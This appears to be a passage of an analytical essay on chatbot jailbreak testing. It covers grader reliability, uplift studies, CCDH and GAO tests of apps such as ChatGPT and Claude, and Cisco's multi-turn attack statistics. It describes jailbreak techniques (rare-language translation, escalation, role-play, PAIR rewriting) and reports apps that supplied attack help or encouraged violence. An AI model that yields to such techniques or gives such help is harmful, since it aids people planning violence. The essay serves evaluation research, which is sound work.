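The lenient graders missed that jailbreaks often make the answers worse. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried this, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent. They then tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so a drop in its scores had to come from worse answers. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o also did worse on harmless multiple-choice questions when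 the researchers applied the same jailbreaks to them.

The models still looked insecure under stricter grading. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models in the main test (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B). The best individual methods used another model to rewrite the request or argue for it in ordinary language. Escalation also uses ordinary language, so it may reduce the quality of the model's answers less than translations and codes do.

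### Graders in 2026

Some researchers still judge replies by searching for refusal phrases, which can badly overstate how often an attack works. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into less common languages and put them to three small open models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when measured by a phrase search, but 2.7% when a model graded the replies using StrongREJECT's instructions. Of 50 final replies the researchers checked from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

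Most newer graders are language models with structured instructions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders with human labels. The best, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. For the violin, it might give most of the weight to who took it and the rest to how and why. JADES matched the human labels on 92% of replies in the first of two datasets and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attempts as successes. StrongREJECT came second. A JailbreakBench grader that gives one overall verdict did much worse on the second dataset, which left out refusals. People had labeled over a third of its reported successes as failures.

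(The inventors of JADES also built the first dataset, which could have favoured it, but it came first on the second one too.)

Graders can also set too high a bar for counting an attack as successful, which makes a chatbot look safer than it is. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same 900 replies and four labels: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The graders labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the replies as compliance. On a second set of 900 replies, one small grader never used the compliance label but still agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time, because most of the replies were refusals and it labelled those correctly.

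The small graders labelled most of the compliant replies as evasive. The instructions defined evasive replies as those that use fiction, role-play or disclaimers without giving harmful detail, and Bin Safi suggests that the small models matched the style and overlooked the content. They would probably make the same mistake with a reply like Copilot's. Even without the three small graders, the highest compliance rate was twice the lowest. Human annotators who labelled a sample found 27% compliance, while the reference grader found 17%. Bin Safi recommends that researchers publish how often each grader used each label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed the problem.

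Automated graders also struggle with long conversations and unfamiliar attacks. On the dialogues in *MultiBreak*, one grader flagged many harmless replies as unsafe, while another rarely did so but agreed poorly with people about some models' replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model graders often do little better than chance when the attacks and the tested models change. *ShallowDefend* reports results from several graders because their verdicts were only moderately correlated.

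Even a good grader can mislead when real failures are rare. Let *a* be the true success rate of an attack, *t* the share of real successes that the grader catches, and *f* the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a test will report on average:

reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose an attack on a chatbot truly succeeds 2% of the time, and the grader flags 90% of real successes (*t* = 0.9) and 6% of failed attempts (*f* = 0.06). The reported success rate is then 0.018 + 0.059, or about 7.7%, and more than three quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. If the true rate is 80%, the reported rate with the same grader is 73%, which is close enough for most purposes. As guardrails improve, researchers need better graders or people to check each reported success.

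### Information that was public anyway

Companies often object that a chatbot does no harm by repeating public information. When CCDH published its results in March 2026, Google told AFP that the tests had used an older model and that its current model gave no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web contains. According to SFist, a San Francisco news site that summarised *New York Times* reporting, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told the *Times* that the chatbots' replies about biological weapons reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

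This is a serious argument. If the novel's ending is on Wikipedia, the detective bot protects very little by refusing to reveal it. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to repeat information found in every library inconveniences students and writers but barely delays anyone who means harm.

The usual reply is that finding, selecting and combining information is itself help. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford who tested a chatbot for its maker, said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A novice using a search engine gets thousands of pages, some of them wrong, and has to work out which ones matter. A chatbot can choose among them, correct the user's mistakes and fit the answer to a particular place and time.

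On this view, failure depends on uplift, which is how much the chatbot's help raises a person's ability to do harm beyond what other sources allow. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure uplift directly. For each prompt, its testers used software to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that material and the chatbot's reply. By this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one reply about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources.

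Comparing replies with a web search is right, but "at least one" is an easy standard to meet when each model gave about 90 replies. The standard also assesses only the text, and a reply that is better than a web search may still not enable anyone to do harm.

A high StrongREJECT score shows that the chatbot gave a useful answer to a forbidden request, but the benchmark doesn't measure uplift. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so that publishing the replies would be safe. The user may therefore have gained nothing that an hour of searching would not have provided.

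The objection is therefore strong for a single well-known fact, such as the location of a school building, but much weaker for a plan that a chatbot has assembled and adapted. It doesn't apply to encouragement, because the harm doesn't come from information. In the CCDH tests, Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

### A trial with 153 novices

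The most direct evidence on uplift comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use leading chatbot models and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

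The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference too small to be meaningful. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, and because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to worry about. The AI group also got further, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

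The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore suggests how much those models could help a novice without that layer of guardrails, rather than how well the guardrails worked. The companies have since replaced all these models with more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

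In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. If a dangerous project depends on such skill, written instructions are not enough, and a chatbot that supplies them is less of a threat. Brent and McKelvey doubt that the barrier is so high, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical work to make a bomb. They also report that three 2024 models gave accurate guidance on recovering a dangerous virus, and conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user.

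One result of the trial supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge, but 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group managed it. Nearly everyone failed the more complex tasks, which fits the opposite view, although the AI models also made factual mistakes on one of those tasks.

The two works disagree less than they seem to. A trial of student volunteers estimates the average effect on ordinary novices, while Brent and McKelvey focus on a rare, determined person, whom a sample of 153 would probably not include. But their evidence on AI is a set of conversations, which shows that the models could describe the steps, not that a novice would succeed by following them.

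Neither work tested a model current in December 2026. If their guardrails failed, newer models could offer considerably more uplift than those of mid-2025, so the trial's modest result is only weak evidence that today's chatbots are safe. It is even weaker evidence for requests outside biology, where a user may need only one answer and no laboratory skill.

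## Tests of the apps people use

Violence is one such area, since many attacks require no special training. Two organisations have tested how far the public chatbot apps help people who plan attacks. CCDH, the campaign group that obtained the school maps and rifle advice described above, worked from a script and counted how often the apps helped. GAO, the congressional audit agency, gave its investigators a goal and let them look for ways around each refusal.

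### Eighteen scenarios in ten apps

CCDH ran its test with CNN and published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget, the testers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. In November and December 2025, they put 18 scenarios to each app and collected 72 replies from each, four for each scenario, for a total of 720. The scenarios included school shootings, religious bombings and high-profile assassinations, according to CCDH's summary as reproduced by beSpacific.

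The testers made the user seem dangerous before he asked about places to attack and weapons to use, according to an extract in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. ASIS International lists the signs: racist remarks, antisemitic ideas, political hatreds and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a sex life.

A user of the detective bot might first write that his sister ruins everything he enjoys, then that somebody ought to get back at her, and then ask which chapter the thief confesses in. The first two messages are worrying, but any reader might ask the last question.

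CCDH's users revealed their aim and then asked questions that could look fairly ordinary on their own, whereas a Crescendo attack starts innocently and hides its aim for as long as possible. CCDH's test therefore mostly checks whether a chatbot will refuse a later request because of an earlier remark. This should be easier for a guardrail than Crescendo, since the user isn't trying to hide anything.

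CCDH counted a reply as assistance if it gave "actionable information" about a location or a weapon, a phrase Greenberg quotes in *8 Out of 10 AI Chatbots Can Assist in Planning Violent Attacks*. CCDH separately judged whether the reply discouraged violence.

| App | Replies that assisted |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% |
| Meta AI | 97% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika | over 50% each, and at least 79% on average |
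| Snapchat's My AI | under 50% |
| Claude | 31% |

The average for the six apps in the middle row was calculated from the other figures. If all ten apps together assisted in 75% of replies, their ten percentages add up to about 750. Perplexity, Meta AI and Claude account for 228 of that and My AI for at most 50, which leaves at least 472 for the other six.

The ten apps discouraged violence in 12% of 720 replies, or about 86, and roughly 55 of those replies came from Claude. The other nine apps together discouraged violence about 5% of the time. Claude's refusals also often included a crisis helpline, according to ASIS International.

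CCDH classed only Character.AI as openly encouraging violence. In one of its seven cases, the app suggested physically assaulting a politician the user disliked. But DeepSeek also came close to encouragement when it wished one would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

### What 72 replies can support

Claude's 76% comes from 72 replies, so chance affects it a good deal. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent replies, the usual 95% margin of error is

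1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.76 and *n* = 72, this gives about 10 percentage points, so Claude's true rate in scenarios like these was probably between 66% and 86%.

The real margin is probably wider, because the replies were not fully independent. The four replies in a scenario followed the same kind of opening remarks, and a model that has recognised a threat once will tend to recognise it again. If *ρ* is the correlation between replies in the same scenario, the margin grows by a factor of

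√(1 + 3*ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 16 points. At a correlation of 1, the four replies provide no more information than one, so Claude's 72 replies count as only 18 and the margin is about 20 points.

These results are precise enough to separate the highest and lowest rates of assistance, but not to rank apps with similar rates. Perplexity assisted 69 percentage points more often than Claude, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain even if replies are correlated. Two apps that each refuse about half or two thirds of the time need to differ by around 16 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and by more if replies are correlated. Perplexity and Meta AI, for example, are too close to rank, because Perplexity assisted only two more times.

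These margins also account only for chance variation. CCDH chose the scenarios, and statistics can't show how well 18 of them represent what troubled teenagers type. Gizmodo called the findings limited in "scope and statistical rigor" but still eyebrow-raising, which seems about right.

### Did refusals become rarer along the way?

Each scenario moved from remarks to requests, but CCDH's headline percentages pool all of an app's replies, early and late, so they can't show whether guardrails weaken during a conversation.

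They do suggest that the 72 replies CCDH graded all answered practical questions. Perplexity assisted in 100% of its replies, which would be very unlikely if some of them answered remarks that asked for no help. If only replies to practical questions were graded, any trend would have to appear between the first such question and the last.

Such a trend would be hard to detect in a single app. Suppose an app refused the first question in 12 of the 18 scenarios and the last question in 8, and the only changes were four from refusing to helping. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would still go the same way one time in eight. Pooling the ten apps would help, since that gives 180 pairs of first and last replies.

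Even a clear fall in the refusal rate would be difficult to interpret, because a question about a building looks more innocent than one about a rifle. The rate could change with the subject, regardless of the conversation's length. Testers could reverse the order of the questions in half of the conversations to account for this. They could also ask the same questions without the opening remarks. If an app helped equally often with and without the remarks, they had no effect.

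### Whether the failures were preventable

OpenAI objected that the study was flawed. The sample was small, but that can't explain why one app assisted all 72 times.

Google's objection that such information is already public applies to some of the replies. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) reports that the apps supplied politicians' office addresses, which politicians publish so that people can reach them. But the objection doesn't explain why so few replies tried to discourage the user.

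CCDH argues that companies could prevent these failures, and Claude's results are the best evidence for this. Claude was a commercial app tested on the same scenarios in the same two months, and it discouraged violence about fifteen times as often as the other nine apps did on average. At least one company was therefore able to achieve this in late 2025, by whatever means.

The comparison omits how often each app refuses harmless requests, which a fair ranking would need to include. Most 13-year-olds who ask for a map of a school have a harmless reason, including some with offensive opinions.

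Grading replies also doesn't measure what a company does after the conversation. CCDH's summary cites a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's staff had flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT and banned the account months earlier, but did not alert the police. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has since said, in an October 30 post, that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. In that post, the company also announced new limits on information about violence and weapons, and a way for ChatGPT to end chats that fixate on violence.

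### Four covert tests

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests in spring 2026 of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms as of that April. The investigators did not follow a fixed list of questions. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the study, and GAO released it to the public on November 18.

With the help of experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb attack to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, and investigators tried to get a usable plan from each platform. GAO's results label the platforms A to D.

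Each of the four platforms resisted, whether by denying requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques, and each platform produced its plan in under 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO first worked out with experts which parts of the plans it could safely validate. It then used research, surveillance and interviews, including one with the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO judged all four plans sufficient to carry out an attack, although they contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that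 would have blocked the view. A careful attacker might have caught these errors on a visit, as the investigators did.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that each chatbot refused at first. A single-turn test that sent only the opening request would therefore have recorded four refusals out of four.

The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage, notes that GAO's Kevin Walsh said the safeguards had "failed", while in the written report they activated and investigators then got around them. Both accounts are accurate, because Walsh was describing the outcome and the report describes the steps that led to it.

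The tests provide little evidence about escalation in particular, because GAO withheld its methods so as not to help attackers. The phrase "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" could mean a gradual build-up, a false story, a fresh chat after each refusal, or all of these. The tests do show that testers could get past an initial refusal on all four platforms.

### Four out of four

GAO tested each platform only once, so four successes in four tests do not establish a failure rate of 100%.

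Four successes in four projects are consistent with any overall success rate from roughly one half upwards. If investigators like these succeeded in only 47% of such projects, they would still get four out of four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The evidence for a single platform is much weaker, because one success in one test would happen one time in twenty even if the true rate were 5%.

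GAO's rate also differs in kind from CCDH's, because it counts whole projects lasting up to 12 hours, in which an investigator could be refused any number of times and still succeed. By the formula for retries, a guardrail that stops 99% of independent attempts would still let at least one of 300 through about 95% of the time, and 12 hours leaves room for 300 attempts at about one every two and a half minutes. A full plan takes more than one successful reply, so the real odds would be lower. But GAO's result is compatible both with guardrails that refuse nearly everything and with guardrails that gave way at the second request.

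In spring 2026, each of the four apps produced such a plan once, which is enough to disprove any claim that the app would never do so for anyone.

### What the letters hide

GAO named the platforms and published the results, but did not say which result belonged to which platform. It also removed details of the models. This keeps would-be attackers from learning which app to use, but other readers can't tell which apps did better either.

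The most useful differences between the platforms are in how they reacted. One locked the investigators' account, but only after giving them the information. Another erased parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the grid, possibly by mistake. Because GAO did not name the platforms, nobody outside GAO and the companies can tell whether either reaction came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, or check whether that platform now reacts faster.

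The late lock matters for OpenAI's argument about biological weapons, which is that an attacker who needs many tailored replies gives the company many chances to notice. Planning an attack over several hours also takes many tailored replies, and none of the four platforms that had those chances stopped the investigators in time.

GAO's results could not rank the four platforms even if GAO named them. It tested two with the bomb scenario and two with the grid scenario, so a difference between the pairs could come from the scenarios. It ran only one test on each platform, so a difference within a pair could come from chance rather than a stricter app. Random assignment kept GAO from choosing which company got the harder scenario, but four platforms are too few for randomization to even out the differences between them.

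### How the companies answered GAO

None of the four companies claimed that its safeguards were unbreakable. In its letter, as Mascaro quotes it, Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. This was also the tactic Talos found most often in the logs of real attackers. Anthropic added that it could not verify GAO's findings. ABC News reports that GAO shared them with companies on request, but a company could receive the findings and still be unable to verify them.

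Google correctly pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also released new ones since the spring. This is a good reason not to apply the results to the apps of December 2026, but only another test could show whether the new models keep refusing as users escalate.

SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, noted that GAO had used a paid American account, which it said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. The result may therefore not apply to free accounts, but this is a weak defence, because a person willing to spend 12 hours planning an attack can also pay for a subscription.

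The strongest objection is that GAO had no control group of investigators doing the same task with a search engine but no chatbot, so the companies are right that the study doesn't measure uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms saved time by assembling viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO could have tested that claim by timing a control group.

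No control group is needed to judge whether the guardrails worked. The apps had refused these requests or removed their own replies, so the material was off limits by the companies' own standards, but the investigators then obtained it anyway.

### Two tests of the same apps

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini took part in both tests, which makes the difference in method easier to see.

| | CCDH and CNN | GAO |
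|---|---|---|
| Date | November–December 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Tester | Poses as a boy of 13 who shows his intentions | Investigator who wants a complete plan |
| After a refusal | Continues with the script | Looks for a way around it |
| Amount of testing | 72 replies per app | One project per app, under 12 hours |
| Result | Assistance in about 75% of replies | A viable plan from every app |
| What it estimates | How often an app helps someone who asks openly | Whether a determined person can succeed at all |

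Claude did best in the CCDH test by a wide margin but still produced a plan for GAO. These results are compatible because an app can refuse most people who ask openly and still have a weakness that a patient investigator finds within a day. The model may also have changed in the months between the two tests.

Each test is relevant to a different kind of user. The CCDH percentages apply to an angry teenager who asks a few questions and may well stop at a refusal, especially one that comes with a helpline. Someone who has already decided on an attack will treat a refusal as an obstacle. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that users in Yemen tried to build missiles with Anthropic's model and failed, so determination is not always enough, at least for a project that hard.

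A test that combined the two designs would measure how often determined people succeed. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points would take up to 96 projects per app. At GAO's limit of 12 hours per project, one investigator would need about 1,150 hours, or 29 working weeks, to finish all 96, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

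## How models compare under single and repeated attempts

Automated tests through the developer interface can cover more models, with far more attempts, than CCDH and GAO managed in the apps. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran such a test for Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products. Their May 2026 report covers 15 closed models, which people can use through a company's service but can't download. The test sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in total, and also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the models.

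The table shows attack success rates for five of the 15 models. One of the five appears in a variant that Conley and Chang count as a sixth model.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
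| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

All 15 models failed some of the multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 failed nine times as often as it did with single prompts, and Gemini 3 Pro four times as often. However, these ratios make models that already fail often on single prompts look better than they are. The failure rate rose by a factor of only 2.6 for Grok without reasoning and five for Claude Opus 4.5, but Grok still failed multi-turn attacks much more often.

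The two Grok rows are the cleanest comparison in the report because they show the same model with and without reasoning before it replies. With reasoning on, its multi-turn rate was half as high. Developers who build apps on the model choose this setting, and their users may never find out which one they have.

Multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its smaller versions, Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%). The smaller models may refuse more often, or their answers may be too poor to count as successful attacks.

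### A fall that extra turns can't explain

Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models, although it failed about a third of the single prompts. Amazon's other two models also did better over several turns than on single prompts. Nova Lite's failure rate fell from about 64% to 29%, and Nova Micro's from 65% to 31%.

Extra turns can't lower a success rate by themselves. Suppose 34 out of 100 people get the detective bot to name the thief with their first message. If all 100 are then free to keep talking, at least 34 of them will end the conversation knowing who took the violin, because a later refusal doesn't take the answer back. In symbols,

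*P*(at least one success in *k* messages) ≥ *P*(success with the first message)

So Cisco's two tests must have differed in something besides the number of turns. The difference could be in what the attacker asked for, how the first message worded the request, or what counted as a success.

Conley and Chang call their evaluation "paired" because they ran both tests on the same models. They don't say that the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks had the same goals, and the labels suggest that they didn't. On its public leaderboard, which grew out of the same research, Cisco sorts single prompts into 21 types of content and multi-turn attacks into a separate list of 96 categories, some as narrow as gold trafficking.

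The attacks also differed in style. Many of the single prompts hide a request behind codes or odd spelling, while the multi-turn attacks rely on conversation. The Nova models may be easy to fool with disguised requests but fairly good at detecting where a conversation is going. Outside filters are another possible explanation. In their introduction to the leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley warn that some cloud providers apply content filters that testers can't switch off, but they don't say which models this affected.

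If different requests can lower Nova's rate, they can also raise another model's. Some of GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% may therefore come from harder requests in the multi-turn set, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of extra turns alone.

Some of it may also be luck. By the formula for retries, five independent tries at Claude Opus 4.5's single-prompt rate would succeed at least once 10.5% of the time, which is very close to its measured 11.16%. Five tries at GPT-5.4's rate would give 13%, about half of what Cisco measured. For Gemini 3 Pro the figure is 63%, compared with a measured 73%. (Five is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the requests were equally hard in both tests.)

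*MultiBreak* comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of turns, since its single prompts and dialogues shared the same harmful aims. But the single prompts were produced with a different method. The paper also grouped the dialogues by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which suggests that it used dialogues already known to work.

### Escalation came last of five strategies

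Conley and Chang also divided the multi-turn attacks by strategy. Gradual escalation, which they label Crescendo, had the lowest average success rate (20.04%), and role-play had the highest (29.89%). Reframing a request after a refusal, splitting a request into pieces, and misdirection fell in between.

Each strategy accounts for roughly 1,400 attacks, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points and is very unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. But the result applies to escalation as Cisco carried it out, and may not mean that the technique is weak. Role-play needs little more than a good opening, while escalation requires the attacker to read each reply and decide how far to go next, which an automated attacker may do badly.

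Attack success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. For each strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Grok without reasoning did badly against all five strategies.

For any single model, the figures by strategy are much less precise. With about 93 attacks per strategy, a success rate of 20% has a margin of error of around eight points, even if all the attacks are independent. A developer would need more data to tell whether escalation or role-play was the bigger problem for its own model.

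### How much of the ranking is noise

Cisco made about 466 multi-turn attacks on each model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1116 × 0.8884 / 466) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. Conley and Chang calculate their margins in this way, and they warn that the method may understate the uncertainty.

It probably does, because the 466 attacks come from only about 97 conversations, nearly five per conversation. The leaderboard has similar counts, 96 categories and five strategies, so a "conversation" in Cisco's count may be one forbidden goal that the attacker pursued with each strategy in turn. If so, the five results for each goal are probably correlated, like CCDH's four replies per scenario.

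With a correlation of *ρ* between them, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + 3.8*ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.5, the margin for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.9 points. At a correlation of 1, it is 6.3 points.

That is wide enough to scramble the top of the ranking. The eight most resistant models had rates between 7.89% and 16.20%:

| Model | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.16% |
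| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.18% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.20% |

Nova 2 Lite leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 3.3 points, but chance could produce a gap of up to 3.8 points between two equally resistant models, even if all the attacks were independent. Claude Opus 4.6 did five points worse than Opus 4.5. That looks like a real decline if the attacks are independent, which gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, but not if they are strongly correlated, which could raise the margin to 9.6. Because the models faced the same bank of attacks, the true margins for comparing them are probably somewhat narrower than the widest ones here.

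The larger differences between models exceed the margin of error. GPT-5.4 did 13.5 points worse than Claude Opus 4.5, and the widest margin of error for that comparison is under 11 points. Gemini 3 Pro did 49 points worse than GPT-5.4. Conley and Chang sort the models into three bands, which are a better guide than the order of models within each band.

### What the percentages leave out

Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and filters used in consumer apps. Anthropic's single-turn tests showed that the system prompt alone can make a large difference, so Cisco's attack success rates for Claude are probably higher than they would be in the app. However, nobody has published a similar comparison for attacks over several turns.

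The prompts were also unusually hard because Cisco's researchers, though they aimed for broad coverage, deliberately included ones with high success rates. Claude's 11% rate is therefore not the share of people trying to misuse it who will succeed, and Conley and Chang caution that the results don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

Conley and Chang took the labels for success and failure from an existing dataset and did not recheck them. The grader can't have wrongly flagged many of Claude Opus 4.5's safe replies to single prompts, because flagging even 6% of them would have pushed the reported rate above 2.19%. But graders may wrongly flag more safe replies in long conversations, which would make the gap between single prompts and multi-turn attacks look larger than it is.

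Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its summary of the report, Cisco argues that if no model is safe on its own, protection has to come from outside the model, and it mentions its product AI Defense. The company therefore gains if every model looks insecure, but it has no obvious reason to make Gemini look worse than Claude.

### Five turns and 88 percent

Some press coverage has merged Cisco's report with a separate story. According to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons by steering the conversations gradually. The Journal published its account in July 2026, two months after Conley and Chang's report. The Next Web put an attack success rate of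 88% beside its headline's claim about biological weapons, so a reader could easily conclude that up to 88% of such requests succeed.

The multi-turn rates range from 8% for Nova 2 Lite to 88% for Grok without reasoning. Neither is among the three chatbots in the five-turn story. The rates cover all kinds of content, and Conley and Chang give no separate rate for biological weapons.

A separate rate for each model would also have been of little use. Biological weapons are one of the 96 categories on Cisco's leaderboard, and most categories in the May report had only five attacks per model, so a model could only score 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Pooling all 15 models gives steadier figures. Across them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time on bomb threats and 61% on murder, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any one topic.

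The Next Web's retelling of the five-turn account doesn't include the number of attempts, so it shows that a patient user could get past the guardrails on this subject, but not how often this would work.

### Open-weight models

In 2025 Cisco ran a similar comparison on eight open-weight models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks, with a success rate of 92.78% on Mistral Large-2. Cisco concludes from the two studies that weakness under multi-turn attack is a structural property of current models. The weakness is common, but the three Nova models are hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

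*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), the report on the open-weight models, links the gap to developers' priorities. Models from developers that concentrate on capability, such as Meta's Llama, had the widest gaps, while a small Gemma model from Google, which stressed safety, had a smaller one. Cisco sees the same tendency among the closed models, but the one with the widest gap is Gemini 3 Pro, also from Google. A company's stated priorities don't seem to predict much about a particular model.

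### Single prompts about terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism launched its benchmark of 27 models, most of them open-weight, at the United Nations on July 1, 2026. Its testers sent only single prompts and did not try again after a refusal, so *Guardrails Under Test* calls every figure a lower bound. That is reasonable for a persistent user, who can always start with the same prompt and then try something else.

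The two safest models were Claude and Falcon3, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. MiniMax, a Chinese model, was close behind. Falcon3 and MiniMax are open-weight, while Claude is closed, so open release did not necessarily mean weak refusals. The two models with their guardrails removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Results also varied widely by subject. The models refused about 80% of prompts about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and planning. *Guardrails Under Test* suggests that developers built guardrails for the questions they expected. With around 90 replies per model, the benchmark can separate a very safe model from a very unsafe one, but it can't determine which of two models with similar scores is safer.

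Other widely used benchmarks also limit each test to one prompt and one reply. One is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Conley and Chang describe it as having over 43,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, all single-turn. A benchmark of that size can measure very precisely how consistently a model refuses direct requests, but it cannot detect whether the model would give in on the third message.

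### Rewriting a prompt until it works

Repeated attempts don't have to take place in one conversation. *aiXamine* (2026) includes the PAIR attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting a single prompt based on the target's replies. The table compares resistance to PAIR with resistance to a collection of fixed jailbreaks. Higher scores mean more resistance.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
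| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |

The first four models are within five points of each other against fixed jailbreaks, but 76 points apart against an attacker who adapts. Conley and Chang found the same widening between Claude, GPT and Gemini with different attacks, so it is less likely to be a product of how Cisco chose its requests.

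Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored 98 and 99 against PAIR, higher than Claude, so a comparison of only the four best-known brands can leave out the top scorer.

### When five conversations decide the order

Very small tests can reverse a ranking. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports five automated conversations with each of three models. The attacker succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6 and once each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, so Claude ranked last.

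Two successes in five conversations are compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%, and one success in five with a rate from under 1% to 72%. Gemini also had an advantage because the attacker model refused to write three of the messages meant for Gemini.

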